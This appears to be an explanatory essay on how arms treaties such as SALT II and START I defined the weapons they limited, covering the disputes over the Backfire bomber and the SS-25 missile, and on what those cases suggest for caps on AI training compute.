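# Disputes over whether weapons fell inside arms treaty categories, and their lessons for AI compute caps

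## How arms treaties define what they limit

A treaty that caps a country's weapons also needs a rule for which weapons count. In the 1970s the Soviet Union flew two large turboprop aircraft of much the same size and design, the Tupolev-95 bomber and the Tupolev-142 submarine hunter. Under SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, Tupolev-95s counted toward the Soviet ceiling of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, but Tupolev-142s did not.

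No measurement separated the Tupolev-142 from the bomber it resembled. The negotiators exempted Tupolev-142 aircraft by name, "in their current configuration", and added that this set no precedent. They also excused these aircraft from the rule that other look-alikes carry a visible sign of their difference, again without setting a precedent. They were stricter about thirty-one Soviet refuelling tankers that shared the design of another bomber, the Myasishchev. The Soviet Union would have six months from the treaty's entry into force to give those tankers visible features showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's job.

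The parties also had to decide what counted as one unit. For land-based and submarine missiles, they counted launchers (a silo, or a tube in a submarine), not missiles. For a heavy bomber that carried only long-range ballistic missiles, they counted the number of missiles it could carry on one mission instead of the bomber. A separate clause excluded all 177 of the United States' old launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were partly dismantled and no longer in use. Clauses like these could change a country's total by more than a hundred without anyone building or scrapping a weapon.

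### The agreements

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, both signed on May 26, 1972. One was a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, and the other was an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and the United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002.

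Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Both governments still said they would keep to it as long as the other did. That political commitment lasted until May 1986, when Ronald Reagan, who had accused the Soviets of several violations, announced that American force decisions would no longer follow the treaty's limits.

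START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, required the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their arsenals, not only cap their growth. The two countries signed it in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994, with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine replacing the Soviet Union as parties, and expired in December 2009.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed no missiles of the kind it covered, so there was no numerical ceiling to dispute. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to build no more. The treaty was in force from June 1988 until the United States withdrew in August 2019.

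The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which is still in force, bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth. More than a hundred states belong to it, including the United States, Russia and China.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a common policy on exports of missiles, drones and their parts, not a treaty. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Each member applies the shared guidelines through its own export law, and no member can enforce them against another in court.

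### What the treaties measured

A ballistic missile burns its rocket engines for the first few minutes of flight, and its warhead then coasts to the target on a path determined mostly by gravity. A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless aircraft, held up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. SALT II defines an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, as a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. The negotiators based that figure on the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union.

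Range is the distance a missile can cover, and payload is the load it carries there. The two depend on each other, since a lighter load generally lets the same missile fly farther. For ballistic missiles the SALT negotiators wanted a measure of lifting power that did not depend on how many warheads a country chose to mount, and they used throw-weight. SALT II defines it as the sum of three things:

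- the reentry vehicles, which are the shells that protect warheads on the way down through the atmosphere;
- the devices that aim or release them;
- the decoys and other aids for getting past defences, along with whatever releases those.

An agreed footnote to this definition sets a threshold for a borderline part. A device that releases several reentry vehicles, or aims a single one, counts toward throw-weight only if it can add no more than 1,000 metres per second to their speed. This is probably because a more powerful device works as another rocket stage, and rocket stages are not part of the load.

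Under SALT II, neither side had inspectors on the other's territory. Each relied on national technical means, the treaty's term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. This did much to shape the treaty's definitions, because neither side could have checked compliance with a rule that depended on something its sensors couldn't detect.

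### Six tests for drawing a category

Treaty drafters have used at least six kinds of test to decide whether a weapon belongs to a category, and SALT II contains an example of each. One example involves MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let a single missile send warheads to several targets.

| Test | Example in SALT II | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A list of named types | Current heavy bombers are the B-52, the B-1, the Tupolev-95 and the Myasishchev | Recognition of the type, under a name both sides accept |
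| A capability | A land-based ballistic missile that can fly more than 5,500 km is an ICBM | An estimate of performance, from flight data or engineering analysis |
| A difference from a baseline | An ICBM is a new type if, for example, its length or throw-weight differs by more than 5% from that of missiles tested by May 1, 1979 | Measurements of the old weapon as well as the new one |
| An observable feature | A tanker with a bomber's airframe escapes the count if its visible features show that it cannot do a bomber's job | Images of the weapon |
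| A record of tests | A missile type counts as MIRVed once one missile of that type has flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles | Observation of flight tests |
| A place or a conduct | Launchers that serve only for testing or training stay outside the ceiling | Knowledge of where the weapon is and what its owner does with it |

A list of named weapons leaves the least room for argument when a treaty is signed, although the United States and the Soviet Union still had to record in SALT II that the American "Bear" and the Soviet "Tupolev-95" were the same aircraft. Such a list cannot cover weapons that do not exist yet. SALT II therefore added a capability test, which covered future bombers that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior to" those on the list. The parties signed without agreeing on criteria for the test, leaving them to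 the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met to discuss compliance. The long dispute over a newer Soviet aircraft, the Backfire, had already shown how important a bomber's capability could be.

A capability test catches a weapon for what it could do, whatever its owner intends. That is its attraction, and also the trouble with it, since a satellite photographs a missile's shape and not its range. In practice the drafters propped capability up with the other tests, and the MIRV rules are a good place to see how. From outside a closed silo, nobody can tell whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten. The parties reached a count anyway, in steps:

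1. They looked to the test record. Two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles on one flight made a missile MIRVed, even if the same missile had also flown with a single warhead.
2. They applied a type rule, under which one proven case settles the matter for every item of the type. Every missile of that type was now MIRVed.
3. They carried the finding over to launchers. If a launcher held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted toward the ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles (test and training launchers excepted).
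4. They required an observable difference for the future. Anyone who built or converted a launcher after the treaty took effect had to make MIRV launchers and other launchers look different from outside.
5. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, they used location alone and counted every ICBM launcher there as a MIRV launcher.

This procedure overcounts MIRVed missiles. Three Soviet ICBM types had flown in both single-warhead and MIRVed versions, and a silo holding the single-warhead version still counted toward the MIRV ceiling. The negotiators accepted that error because each side could apply the rule with its own sensors. Counting the actual warheads in each silo would have been more accurate in theory, but nearly useless without inspectors.

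Observable differences can meet a weak or a strong standard. Under the weak standard, two weapons need only look different from outside. Under the strong standard, which SALT II calls "functionally related observable differences", the visible difference must relate to what the weapon does. An aircraft with no bomb bay would be an example. The parties required the strong standard for an aircraft to leave the heavy bomber category altogether. The weak standard was enough for a B-52 or Tupolev-95 that remained a heavy bomber but was said not to carry long-range cruise missiles. A marking unrelated to function is easy to add and remove, so it helps honest parties keep accurate counts but gives less protection against a country that means to cheat.

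Some definitions depend on a weapon's origin and need a separate rule on what countries may do. SALT II defines "bombers" as airplanes of types initially built to carry bombs or missiles. That definition alone would let a country convert airliners into bombers without counting them, so the parties also promised not to convert other aircraft to a heavy bomber's mission.

No combination of tests could distinguish one pair of Soviet missiles, the SS-16 and the SS-20, well enough. The SS-16 was an ICBM and fell under the treaty. The SS-20 appeared to share a number of its components but had a shorter range and fell outside the treaty. American negotiators expected that deployments of the two would be very hard to tell apart, so they asked for a ban on the SS-16. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the missile, or to produce its third stage.

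### The vocabulary of AI computation

Proposals to limit AI computation raise the same kind of question about workloads, the jobs that computer chips run. The workloads that matter here all involve an AI model, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters until the model does what its developers want.

The usual measure of how much training a model has had is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at

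training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, as its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passed on a clarification that the figure covers all stages of training, and took it as bad news for agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters. If strong models need less computation than outsiders had assumed, more of the world's clusters are big enough to train one.

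Training happens in stages. Pre-training comes first and gives a model its general abilities. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training is any training after that. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually for a particular task or style of behaviour. A company can fine-tune a model that somebody else pre-trained, often with a tiny fraction of the original computation.

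In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Inference means using a trained model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token and does not change the parameters.

A compute cap is a limit on this arithmetic, and it comes in two forms. The first is a ceiling, in FLOP, on the training of a model. The draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligent AI until people can build it safely, takes this approach. The second form limits how a company divides its computation among different kinds of work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests as one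 option that AI companies spend at least 70% of their computation on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a milder illustration, in which research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%. A limit on shares needs no FLOP ceiling for any single model, but compliance depends on how each workload is classified.

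Kaplan describes a different proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which companies would each adopt "common limits" based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would test a model's capability, regardless of how much computation a company used to reach it.

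No treaty capped AI computation as of early December 2026. The United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and in November that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither step limits training. Support for a slowdown had advanced further within the industry. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), though Anthropic's chief executive still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed going further, with bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo,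 *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026), while the White House had chosen a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

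## Whether the Backfire was an intercontinental bomber

The Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, is a twin-engined Soviet jet bomber with wings that swing back for high speed. An American satellite photographed one at a factory in Kazan in August 1969, and the aircraft entered service in 1974. The Soviet Union divided its Backfires about equally between long-range air force units and the navy, and based them for attacks on ships and on targets around the edges of Europe and Asia. American agencies mostly agreed about that, but they disagreed about whether the aircraft could also bomb the United States and how much that mattered if the Soviets had no plan to use it that way.

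On the day they signed SALT II, the Soviets declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers. The total of 2,504 was already 104 above the treaty's ceiling of 2,400, so if the Backfire had counted as a heavy bomber, they would have had to give up one more launcher or bomber for each Backfire they kept. By American count, they had built 120 Backfires by early 1976.

### A definition without a range

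In the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the definition of a heavy bomber (Article II, paragraph 3) has four clauses:

- (a) the four current types that it names, two American and two Soviet;
- (b) future types that can carry out a heavy bomber's mission as well as those aircraft, or better;
- (c) types equipped for cruise missiles that can fly more than 600 km;
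- (d) types equipped for ballistic missiles that an aircraft launches, again with a range above 600 km.

No clause sets a range for bombers like the 5,500 km that defines an ICBM. The 600 km figure applies to the missiles the aircraft carries.

The Backfire fitted this scheme badly. Clause (a) did not name it. By 1979 it had been in service for five years, so it was hardly a future type under clause (b), although a much improved version might have been. Clause (c) would have covered a Backfire with long-range cruise missiles, but its missiles at the time had an operational range of only about 280 km.

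Clause (b) also depends on what a heavy bomber's mission is, which the treaty does not specify. A bomber that can reach the other country but not return performs the mission in a similar manner if the mission is just to deliver nuclear weapons there, but not if it is to drop a heavy load and come home. The clause sets no conditions on load, height, speed or refuelling.

In the spring of 1975 a working group in the American delegation tried to define "heavy bomber" and several other terms. According to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a study Croker wrote as an Air Force colonel at a State Department seminar in 1979–80, the group's members were quarrelling so badly by May that the head of the delegation, U. Alexis Johnson, ordered them to stop. Refuelling was a particular problem. American bombers relied heavily on tanker aircraft, and the United States wanted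 to keep its tankers out of the talks, so its negotiators at first based their arguments only on how far a Backfire could fly without refuelling.

### Why nobody could give one figure

An aircraft's range depends on how much fuel it holds and how fast it burns that fuel. Both were in doubt for the Backfire, and the burn rate also varies from flight to flight.

A jet goes farthest when it flies high and below the speed of sound. It burns much more fuel per kilometre in the thick air near the ground, where a bomber flies to hide from radar. Supersonic flight also uses a lot of fuel. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) reprinted estimates that the Backfire's engines used more than three times as much fuel for each unit of thrust with their afterburners on (an afterburner sprays extra fuel into the exhaust). The same estimates gave a combat radius (the distance an aircraft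 can go and still return, or about half its range) of 6,000 km for a mission flown entirely at high altitude and 4,250 km for one with a low stretch in the middle. Both distances now look far too high, but the gap between them gives an idea of how much altitude matters.

A worked example shows how easily the answer changes. It uses the Backfire range that became public after the Cold War, about 6,800 km, and SALT II's figure of 5,500 km for the shortest distance between the two mainlands. It assumes that a kilometre flown near the ground uses as much fuel as two at high altitude, and it ignores wind, fuel reserves and the distance from each border to the nearest base or target.

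| Assumed mission | Arithmetic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Out and back, no refuelling | 6,800 ÷ 2 = 3,400 km | Must turn back 2,100 km short of the United States |
| One way, high all the way | 6,800 − 5,500 = 1,300 km | Crosses the border with 1,300 km of flying left |
| One way, last 1,500 km near the ground | 3,800 km high + 1,500 km low = 5,300 km | Runs out of fuel 200 km short |
| Out and back, one refuelling | Fills its tanks 4,200 km out, then flies 1,300 km on and 5,500 km home | Reaches the border and returns |
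| One way, with the US Air Force's estimate of range | 10,000 − 5,500 = 4,500 km | Crosses the border with 4,500 km left |
| Out and back, with the same estimate | 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 km | Must turn back 500 km short |

Even by the Air Force's figure, a Backfire could not have made this return trip without a tanker. Much of the argument over range was about how far into the United States it could fly one way. The crew might survive such a flight by landing in a third country. The range needed also depended on where the bomber took off. Bases in the far east of Siberia are much less than 5,500 km from Alaska, and Arctic bases would shorten many routes over the pole.

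### The American estimates

American analysts had to estimate the fuel load from photographs. By the mid-1970s their best satellites could show details smaller than 30 cm, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, a history drawn largely from declassified papers. Analysts measured the fuselage, calculated its internal volume and estimated how much of it could hold fuel. To estimate the range, they also made assumptions about the engines and about the bomber's altitude and speed during each part of the mission. An error at any step affected the range estimate.

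| Estimate | Range without refuelling |
|---|---|
| Preliminary American analysis, early 1970s | 4,775–5,200 nautical miles (about 8,800–9,600 km) |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525–4,150 nautical miles (about 6,500–7,700 km) |
| US Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 nautical miles (about 10,000 km) |
| Range known after the Cold War | about 3,700 nautical miles (6,800 km) |

The early estimates of the Backfire's range agreed fairly well. North American Rockwell, General Dynamics, Britain's Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's own technology analysts had all estimated longer ranges than the CIA later did, and Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, asked why the CIA's estimate differed. The CIA office in charge replied that the earlier studies had all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were a more powerful version of those on the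 Soviet supersonic airliner, and that the aircraft took off and cruised under ideal conditions. If so, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The CIA had new intelligence that changed these assumptions. The details remain classified, but the intelligence included satellite images, intercepted communications and possibly data radioed from test flights.

An overestimate of the Backfire's fuel load may explain much of the gap. Western reference works of the 1970s listed the load as about 68 tonnes. Bill Sweetman, an aviation journalist, and a colleague estimated 50 tonnes from a grainy magazine photograph. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could hold little fuel, and that tanks could not extend all the way forward to the cockpit because the aircraft would lose its balance as they emptied. In 1992 Sweetman saw a fact sheet from the Tupolev design bureau that gave 54 tonnes.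 If range is proportional to fuel, an aircraft that flies 6,800 km on 54 tonnes would fly about 8,600 km on 68, which is close to the low end of the preliminary estimates.

Keegan also claimed that the larger wing of the main production model gave it more range, but the CIA cited an unpublished NASA study in which extra drag cancelled the benefit. He could also point to the in-flight refuelling probe on every Backfire seen by then, which was good evidence that its designers wanted the option of longer missions. But the Soviet Union had few tankers, and analysts saw no sign that it was building more for the Backfire.

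Each side accused the other of distorting the estimates. *Reckless Concession*, a 1976 newspaper column, called the CIA's estimate "politically convenient" for an administration that wanted a treaty, and said the new range was about half the old one. The actual cut was closer to a quarter, and other agencies had known of the CIA's new analysis since April 1975, so the change was less sudden than the columnist suggested. On the other side, an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which had studied the bomber for the CIA, told Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless its team changed its figures. That account is secondhand, and the eventual range figure of 6,800 km, near the low end of the CIA's estimates, is better evidence than either accusation. A Navy officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 thought the evidence was inconclusive and the answers were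 "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

In December 1976 the agencies set out their disagreement in a joint National Intelligence Estimate. All of them accepted that the Backfire had some capability against the United States without refuelling. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, sided with the Air Force in calling this capability "significant", while the CIA and the State Department called it "marginal".

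The US intelligence agencies split differently on how the Soviets would use the aircraft. The CIA and the State Department were among those that thought intercontinental missions unlikely, because the Soviets would almost certainly improve the bomber or build suitable tankers before assigning it such missions. The DIA, the Air Force, the Army and the Energy Research and Development Administration declined to join that judgment. They thought the evidence showed only the Backfire's current main missions, and that the Soviets could use its longer range whenever they chose. Only the Air Force predicted that some Backfires would have missions against the 48 contiguous states.

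### From Vladivostok to Vienna

When the talks opened in 1969, the Americans defined a strategic weapon as one with intercontinental reach, while the Soviets included any weapon that could hit the other side's homeland, wherever it started from. The Soviet definition would have covered American aircraft based in Europe and Asia, the so-called forward-based systems. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, thought this issue critical to relations with NATO, according to *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office. The Backfire was awkward for both governments. The Americans wanted to count a medium-sized bomber for what it might do on a long one-way flight, while the Soviets, who had wanted to count American fighter-bombers, now insisted that the Backfire had a regional role.

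At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles. Both understood that the total included bombers, but their published statement did not mention them. Kissinger told reporters right afterwards that neither the Backfire nor the American FB-111 would count as a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the talks, wanted about 50 Backfires counted in the Soviet total. Kissinger soon let the American delegation raise the subject. In early 1975 the Soviets offered a draft treaty that left out the Backfire, and the Americans offered one that included it.

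Brezhnev assured Ford at Helsinki in July 1975 that the Backfire could not be used against the United States. In January 1976 Kissinger went to Moscow to get a firmer assurance. His first proposal exempted the 120 Backfires already built but counted every later one, along with the ships, submarines and bombers that carried cruise missiles. The Soviets rejected it.

In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*, Kissinger described the evening session that followed. He asked what flight profile the Soviet assurance on range assumed, and how far the aircraft could fly if it stayed high and subsonic. General Kozlov only repeated the official figure, a "maximum operational" radius of 2,200 to 2,400 km. Double that is 4,400 to 4,800 km, roughly two-thirds of the range that later became public. The Soviets may have understated the range, or they may have assumed a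 mission with a supersonic dash or a low approach. Kissinger could not tell which without the flight profile.

Kissinger used the figure anyway. He asked why the Soviets would not limit a bomber with a radius of 2,200 to 2,400 km when the United States was offering to limit cruise missiles with ranges of up to 2,500 km on surface ships. He proposed a separate five-year deal, lasting until the end of 1982, that would limit the Soviets to 275 Backfires and the United States to 25 surface ships with cruise missiles. Brezhnev did not reject this outright, but he and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, repeated that the Backfire was not strategic. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, answered Kissinger's argument about capability by citing the aircraft's purpose. He "guaranteed" that the Politburo would never agree to count it, because its members had approved it as a weapon for regional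 attack.

The January talks produced no agreement. Ford's officials then offered a separate three-year package covering the Backfire and cruise missiles, with a freeze on Backfire production. The Soviets angrily refused that too.

Under Jimmy Carter, the Americans stopped trying to count the bomber and asked for promises about it instead. According to Croker, Brezhnev saw the matter as one of personal honour because he had given his word to two administrations, so the two sides handled it outside the regular negotiations. In September 1977, Gromyko proposed a letter of assurances. The following April, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked for a constant production rate, a ban on forward basing and restrictions on training, but Gromyko rejected parts of the request. Vance considered a production limit critical but was less sure about a ban on upgrades to range and payload, because he doubted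 the United States could verify one.

The last dispute was over the Backfire's production rate. In Vienna in June 1979, Brezhnev read out a promise not to raise production above "the present rate". Carter asked him to confirm that this meant 30 aircraft a year, but Gromyko refused to answer. The argument continued the next day, when Carter gave what Croker's source describes as a table-pounding lecture, and Brezhnev then confirmed the figure of 30.

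In a written statement dated June 16, Brezhnev called the Backfire a medium-range bomber. The Soviets promised not to increase the bomber's radius of action so that it could strike the United States, not to give it that ability "in any other manner, including by in-flight refueling", and not to raise its production rate. Carter replied that the United States was entering SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the treaty.

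In the first promise, Brezhnev pledged not to give the aircraft the ability to reach the United States. This implied that it had no such ability, but American intelligence disagreed, and even the CIA thought it had a little. The promise also refers to the aircraft's radius, which normally assumes a return trip, while the Americans worried a good deal about one-way flights. If Brezhnev's pledges covered those flights at all, it was under the words "any other manner".

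### Should it have counted?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the Backfire counted throughout the negotiations. They argued that technical analysis showed it could reach the United States, and that a treaty limiting such bombers should therefore limit this one. A comparison with the older Myasishchev, one of the four named types, also supported their case. The Backfire could carry a similar load, and as late as March 1977 the official American position was that the two were comparable. It is hard to defend a treaty that counts the older aircraft but exempts a newer, faster one, particularly when the newer one is the only long-range Soviet bomber still in production.

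Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's second defence secretary, answered the objection about range by arguing that Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States on one-way missions ending in third countries. With Arctic bases and refuelling, he added, they could do the same and return. Only the claim about one-way missions depended on a high estimate of the bomber's range. A country can build tankers and move squadrons much faster than it can design a new bomber, so treaty categories based on aircraft's current bases and missions can go out of date within a few years.

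The case against counting the Backfire as an intercontinental bomber begins with how the Soviets used it. They had based it for regional and naval missions and bought few tankers, and its design suited a supersonic dash or a low approach through heavy defences. If a possible one-way strike is enough to make a bomber strategic, there is a strong case for counting American aircraft in Europe too. The State Department thought the United States would lose far more than it gained by reopening that subject. Officials in the defence secretary's office under Harold Brown also doubted that counting the Backfire had much military value. They called it either the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy one, and reckoned that after an attack by Soviet ICBMs it could only "make the rubble bounce". Nearly everyone outside the Joint Chiefs believed the Soviets would give up the treaty rather than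 count the aircraft.

Which side was right depends on the question. The Joint Chiefs had a good argument that the Backfire met SALT II's definition of the category, because clause (b) compares what a bomber can do with what the listed bombers can do. Having a regional role does not exempt an aircraft under that test. Their argument was weaker on the word "mission", because a range of 6,800 km falls well short of a return flight and the treaty has no provision that a one-way flight is enough.

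Later events suggest that leaving the Backfire out was not a bad bargain. As more of the bombers entered service, satellites showed them at bases suited to regional and naval missions, and no large tanker fleet appeared. This does not vindicate every step of the argument for exclusion, because a capability test is meant to protect against a change of plan, and the fact that the Soviets kept to their plan is weak evidence about how likely a change was. But that protection would have required giving up a great deal, and the Soviets would have had to make visible preparations before changing course.

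### What became of the assurance

The two governments disagreed about the assurance within two months. In August 1979 the White House told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that any significant upgrade in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurance. The Soviets responded that American interpretations of their statement did not bind them.

The Soviet air force temporarily deployed Backfires to Arctic bases in 1983, 1984 and 1985. In December 1985, Ronald Reagan's directive on compliance, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985), called these deployments inconsistent with the Soviet promise not to give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States.

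The charge is hard to assess. Moving a bomber north does not increase its radius, but it brings more of the United States within that radius, which could count as giving the bomber the ability to strike the country "in any other manner". However, Vance had asked in 1978 for a ban on forward basing, and the final statement does not contain one. Soviet naval Backfires had also been using the same Arctic bases since 1975, four years before Brezhnev made his promise.

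The production limit held up better, probably because it was a number that satellites could help to check. Reagan restated the limit of 30 a year in the same directive. The declassified text, which has gaps, contains no finding that the Soviets had exceeded it. American photo analysts put output at 30.5 aircraft for the year to July 1983, which is as close to the limit as such a count is likely to get. According to the press report *Soviets Plans Surpass Limits Called For in Missile Treaty*, intelligence officials later expected the rate to stay at 30 through the 1990s, but production ended in 1993, after just under 500 aircraft.

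In the START I talks, the Americans again tried to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber but settled for a promise. The Soviet declaration of July 31, 1991, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991), repeats the pledge on intercontinental range and refuelling. It sets a ceiling of 300 air force Backfires and 200 naval ones instead of a production rate, and states that the aircraft "will not be subject to" the treaty. Officials in Washington described the declaration as politically binding. Their commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, explains that this meant the United States could respond politically if the Soviets broke it, but could not enforce it under international law.

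The START negotiators set a range threshold for future bombers, which their predecessors had not managed to do. A new type counts as a heavy bomber if it can fly more than 8,000 km, or if it carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The range is measured without refuelling, with 7,500 kg of weapons and on a specified flight profile. This threshold falls between the CIA's highest estimate for the Backfire, about 7,700 km, and the Air Force's 10,000 km, although the agencies may not have assumed the same load. The negotiators also took some account of a bomber's role, exempting bombers built only for use at sea as long as they carry no long-range nuclear cruise missiles and do not derive from a bomber that counts as heavy.

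They added a size test that can be checked by satellite. Any new bomber with an area of more than 310 square metres, viewed from above, counts automatically unless its owner convinces the other side that it meets neither criterion. American officials explained in a commentary, also reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, that the figure would catch new aircraft of about the Backfire's size. Under such a rule in 1976, Kozlov could not have withheld the flight profile and still expected the Americans to exclude the bomber.

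## Whether the SS-25 was a new missile or an improved old one

The SS-25 is a Soviet ICBM that carries one warhead and travels on a truck. The Soviets first flew it on February 8, 1983, about three months after they began testing the ten-warhead SS-24. SALT II let each side have only one new type of ICBM, and the Soviets had already told the Americans that the SS-24 was their new type. They described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

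The dispute over the SS-25 was narrower than the one over the Backfire, because nobody doubted that the SS-25 was an ICBM. The question was whether it differed from the SS-13 by more than 5%, and the United States did not know the SS-13 very well.

### The rule and its margin

In the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side promised "not to flight-test or deploy new types of ICBMs", with an exception for one light missile. ("Light" meant no heavier than the Soviet SS-19.) A missile was new if it differed from those flown by May 1, 1979, in any one of these respects:

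- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage;
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by "in excess of five percent".

Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. The margin applied to decreases as well as increases, so a missile 6% shorter than its predecessor also counted as new. A missile could lose more weight than the margin allowed without counting as new only if the country removed warheads or decoys, along with some of the propellant.

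The list leaves out guidance, materials and warhead design. A country could therefore replace almost everything inside a missile and still call it the old type. The Carter administration first wanted to ban nearly all changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), but the Pentagon, which had planned upgrades of its own, objected, as did the Soviets. American officials also realised that changes smaller than 5% would be hard to detect with aerial photography and remote sensors. The two delegations agreed on the substance of the 5% rule in 1978. One senior American official expected the Soviets to make "endless, elegant modifications" within it.

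Allowing one new missile was also a compromise. Each side proposed a complete ban on new ICBMs, but at different times. The Americans wanted room for the MX, a large missile with many warheads, and the Soviets wanted a single-warhead successor to their ageing SS-11. Most Carter officials thought the treaty would make the Soviets choose between a missile like the MX and a new single-warhead one, but the Soviets got both with the SS-24 and the SS-25.

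After the delegations had agreed on the margin, the Soviets suddenly proposed applying it only to increases in size. American analysts suspected the Soviets planned to build new, smaller missiles, and the final text limited both increases and decreases. The Federation of American Scientists thought the Soviets might then have found their loophole in the SS-13, which almost everyone had forgotten.

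The treaty's agreed data are counts of launchers and bombers, and it gives no length or weight for any existing missile. The baseline for the one new type was to be its dimensions and weights at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, and later missiles had to stay within 5% of those values. The parties agreed on no such method for missiles that had already flown, so they had a margin for the SS-13 but no agreed measurements to apply it to.

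### The American finding, 1983 to 1986

The SS-13 and the SS-25 both had three stages and burned solid fuel, so the SS-25 passed the first two parts of the test. In early 1983 American officials said privately that its dimensions and throw-weight differed substantially from the SS-13's. But in March, after an interagency review, Reagan said it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation.

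President Reagan's first formal report to Congress, on January 23, 1984, called the missile a "probable violation" on evidence that was "somewhat ambiguous" (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration dropped the word "probable" in its message to Congress of February 1, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). A White House directive that month cited "convincing evidence" from two years of tests. By December 1985 the Soviets had begun to deploy the missile, which the White House counted as a further violation. Its December directive named throw-weight as the basis for the finding. The reports described all this as a breach of the Soviets' political commitment to SALT II, not of a legal obligation.

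The Soviets rejected the charge throughout. In June 1985, the news agency TASS said there was no second new type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. In October, the day after Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger publicly confirmed the deployment, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that nothing the Soviets had deployed "could be considered a breach", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*.

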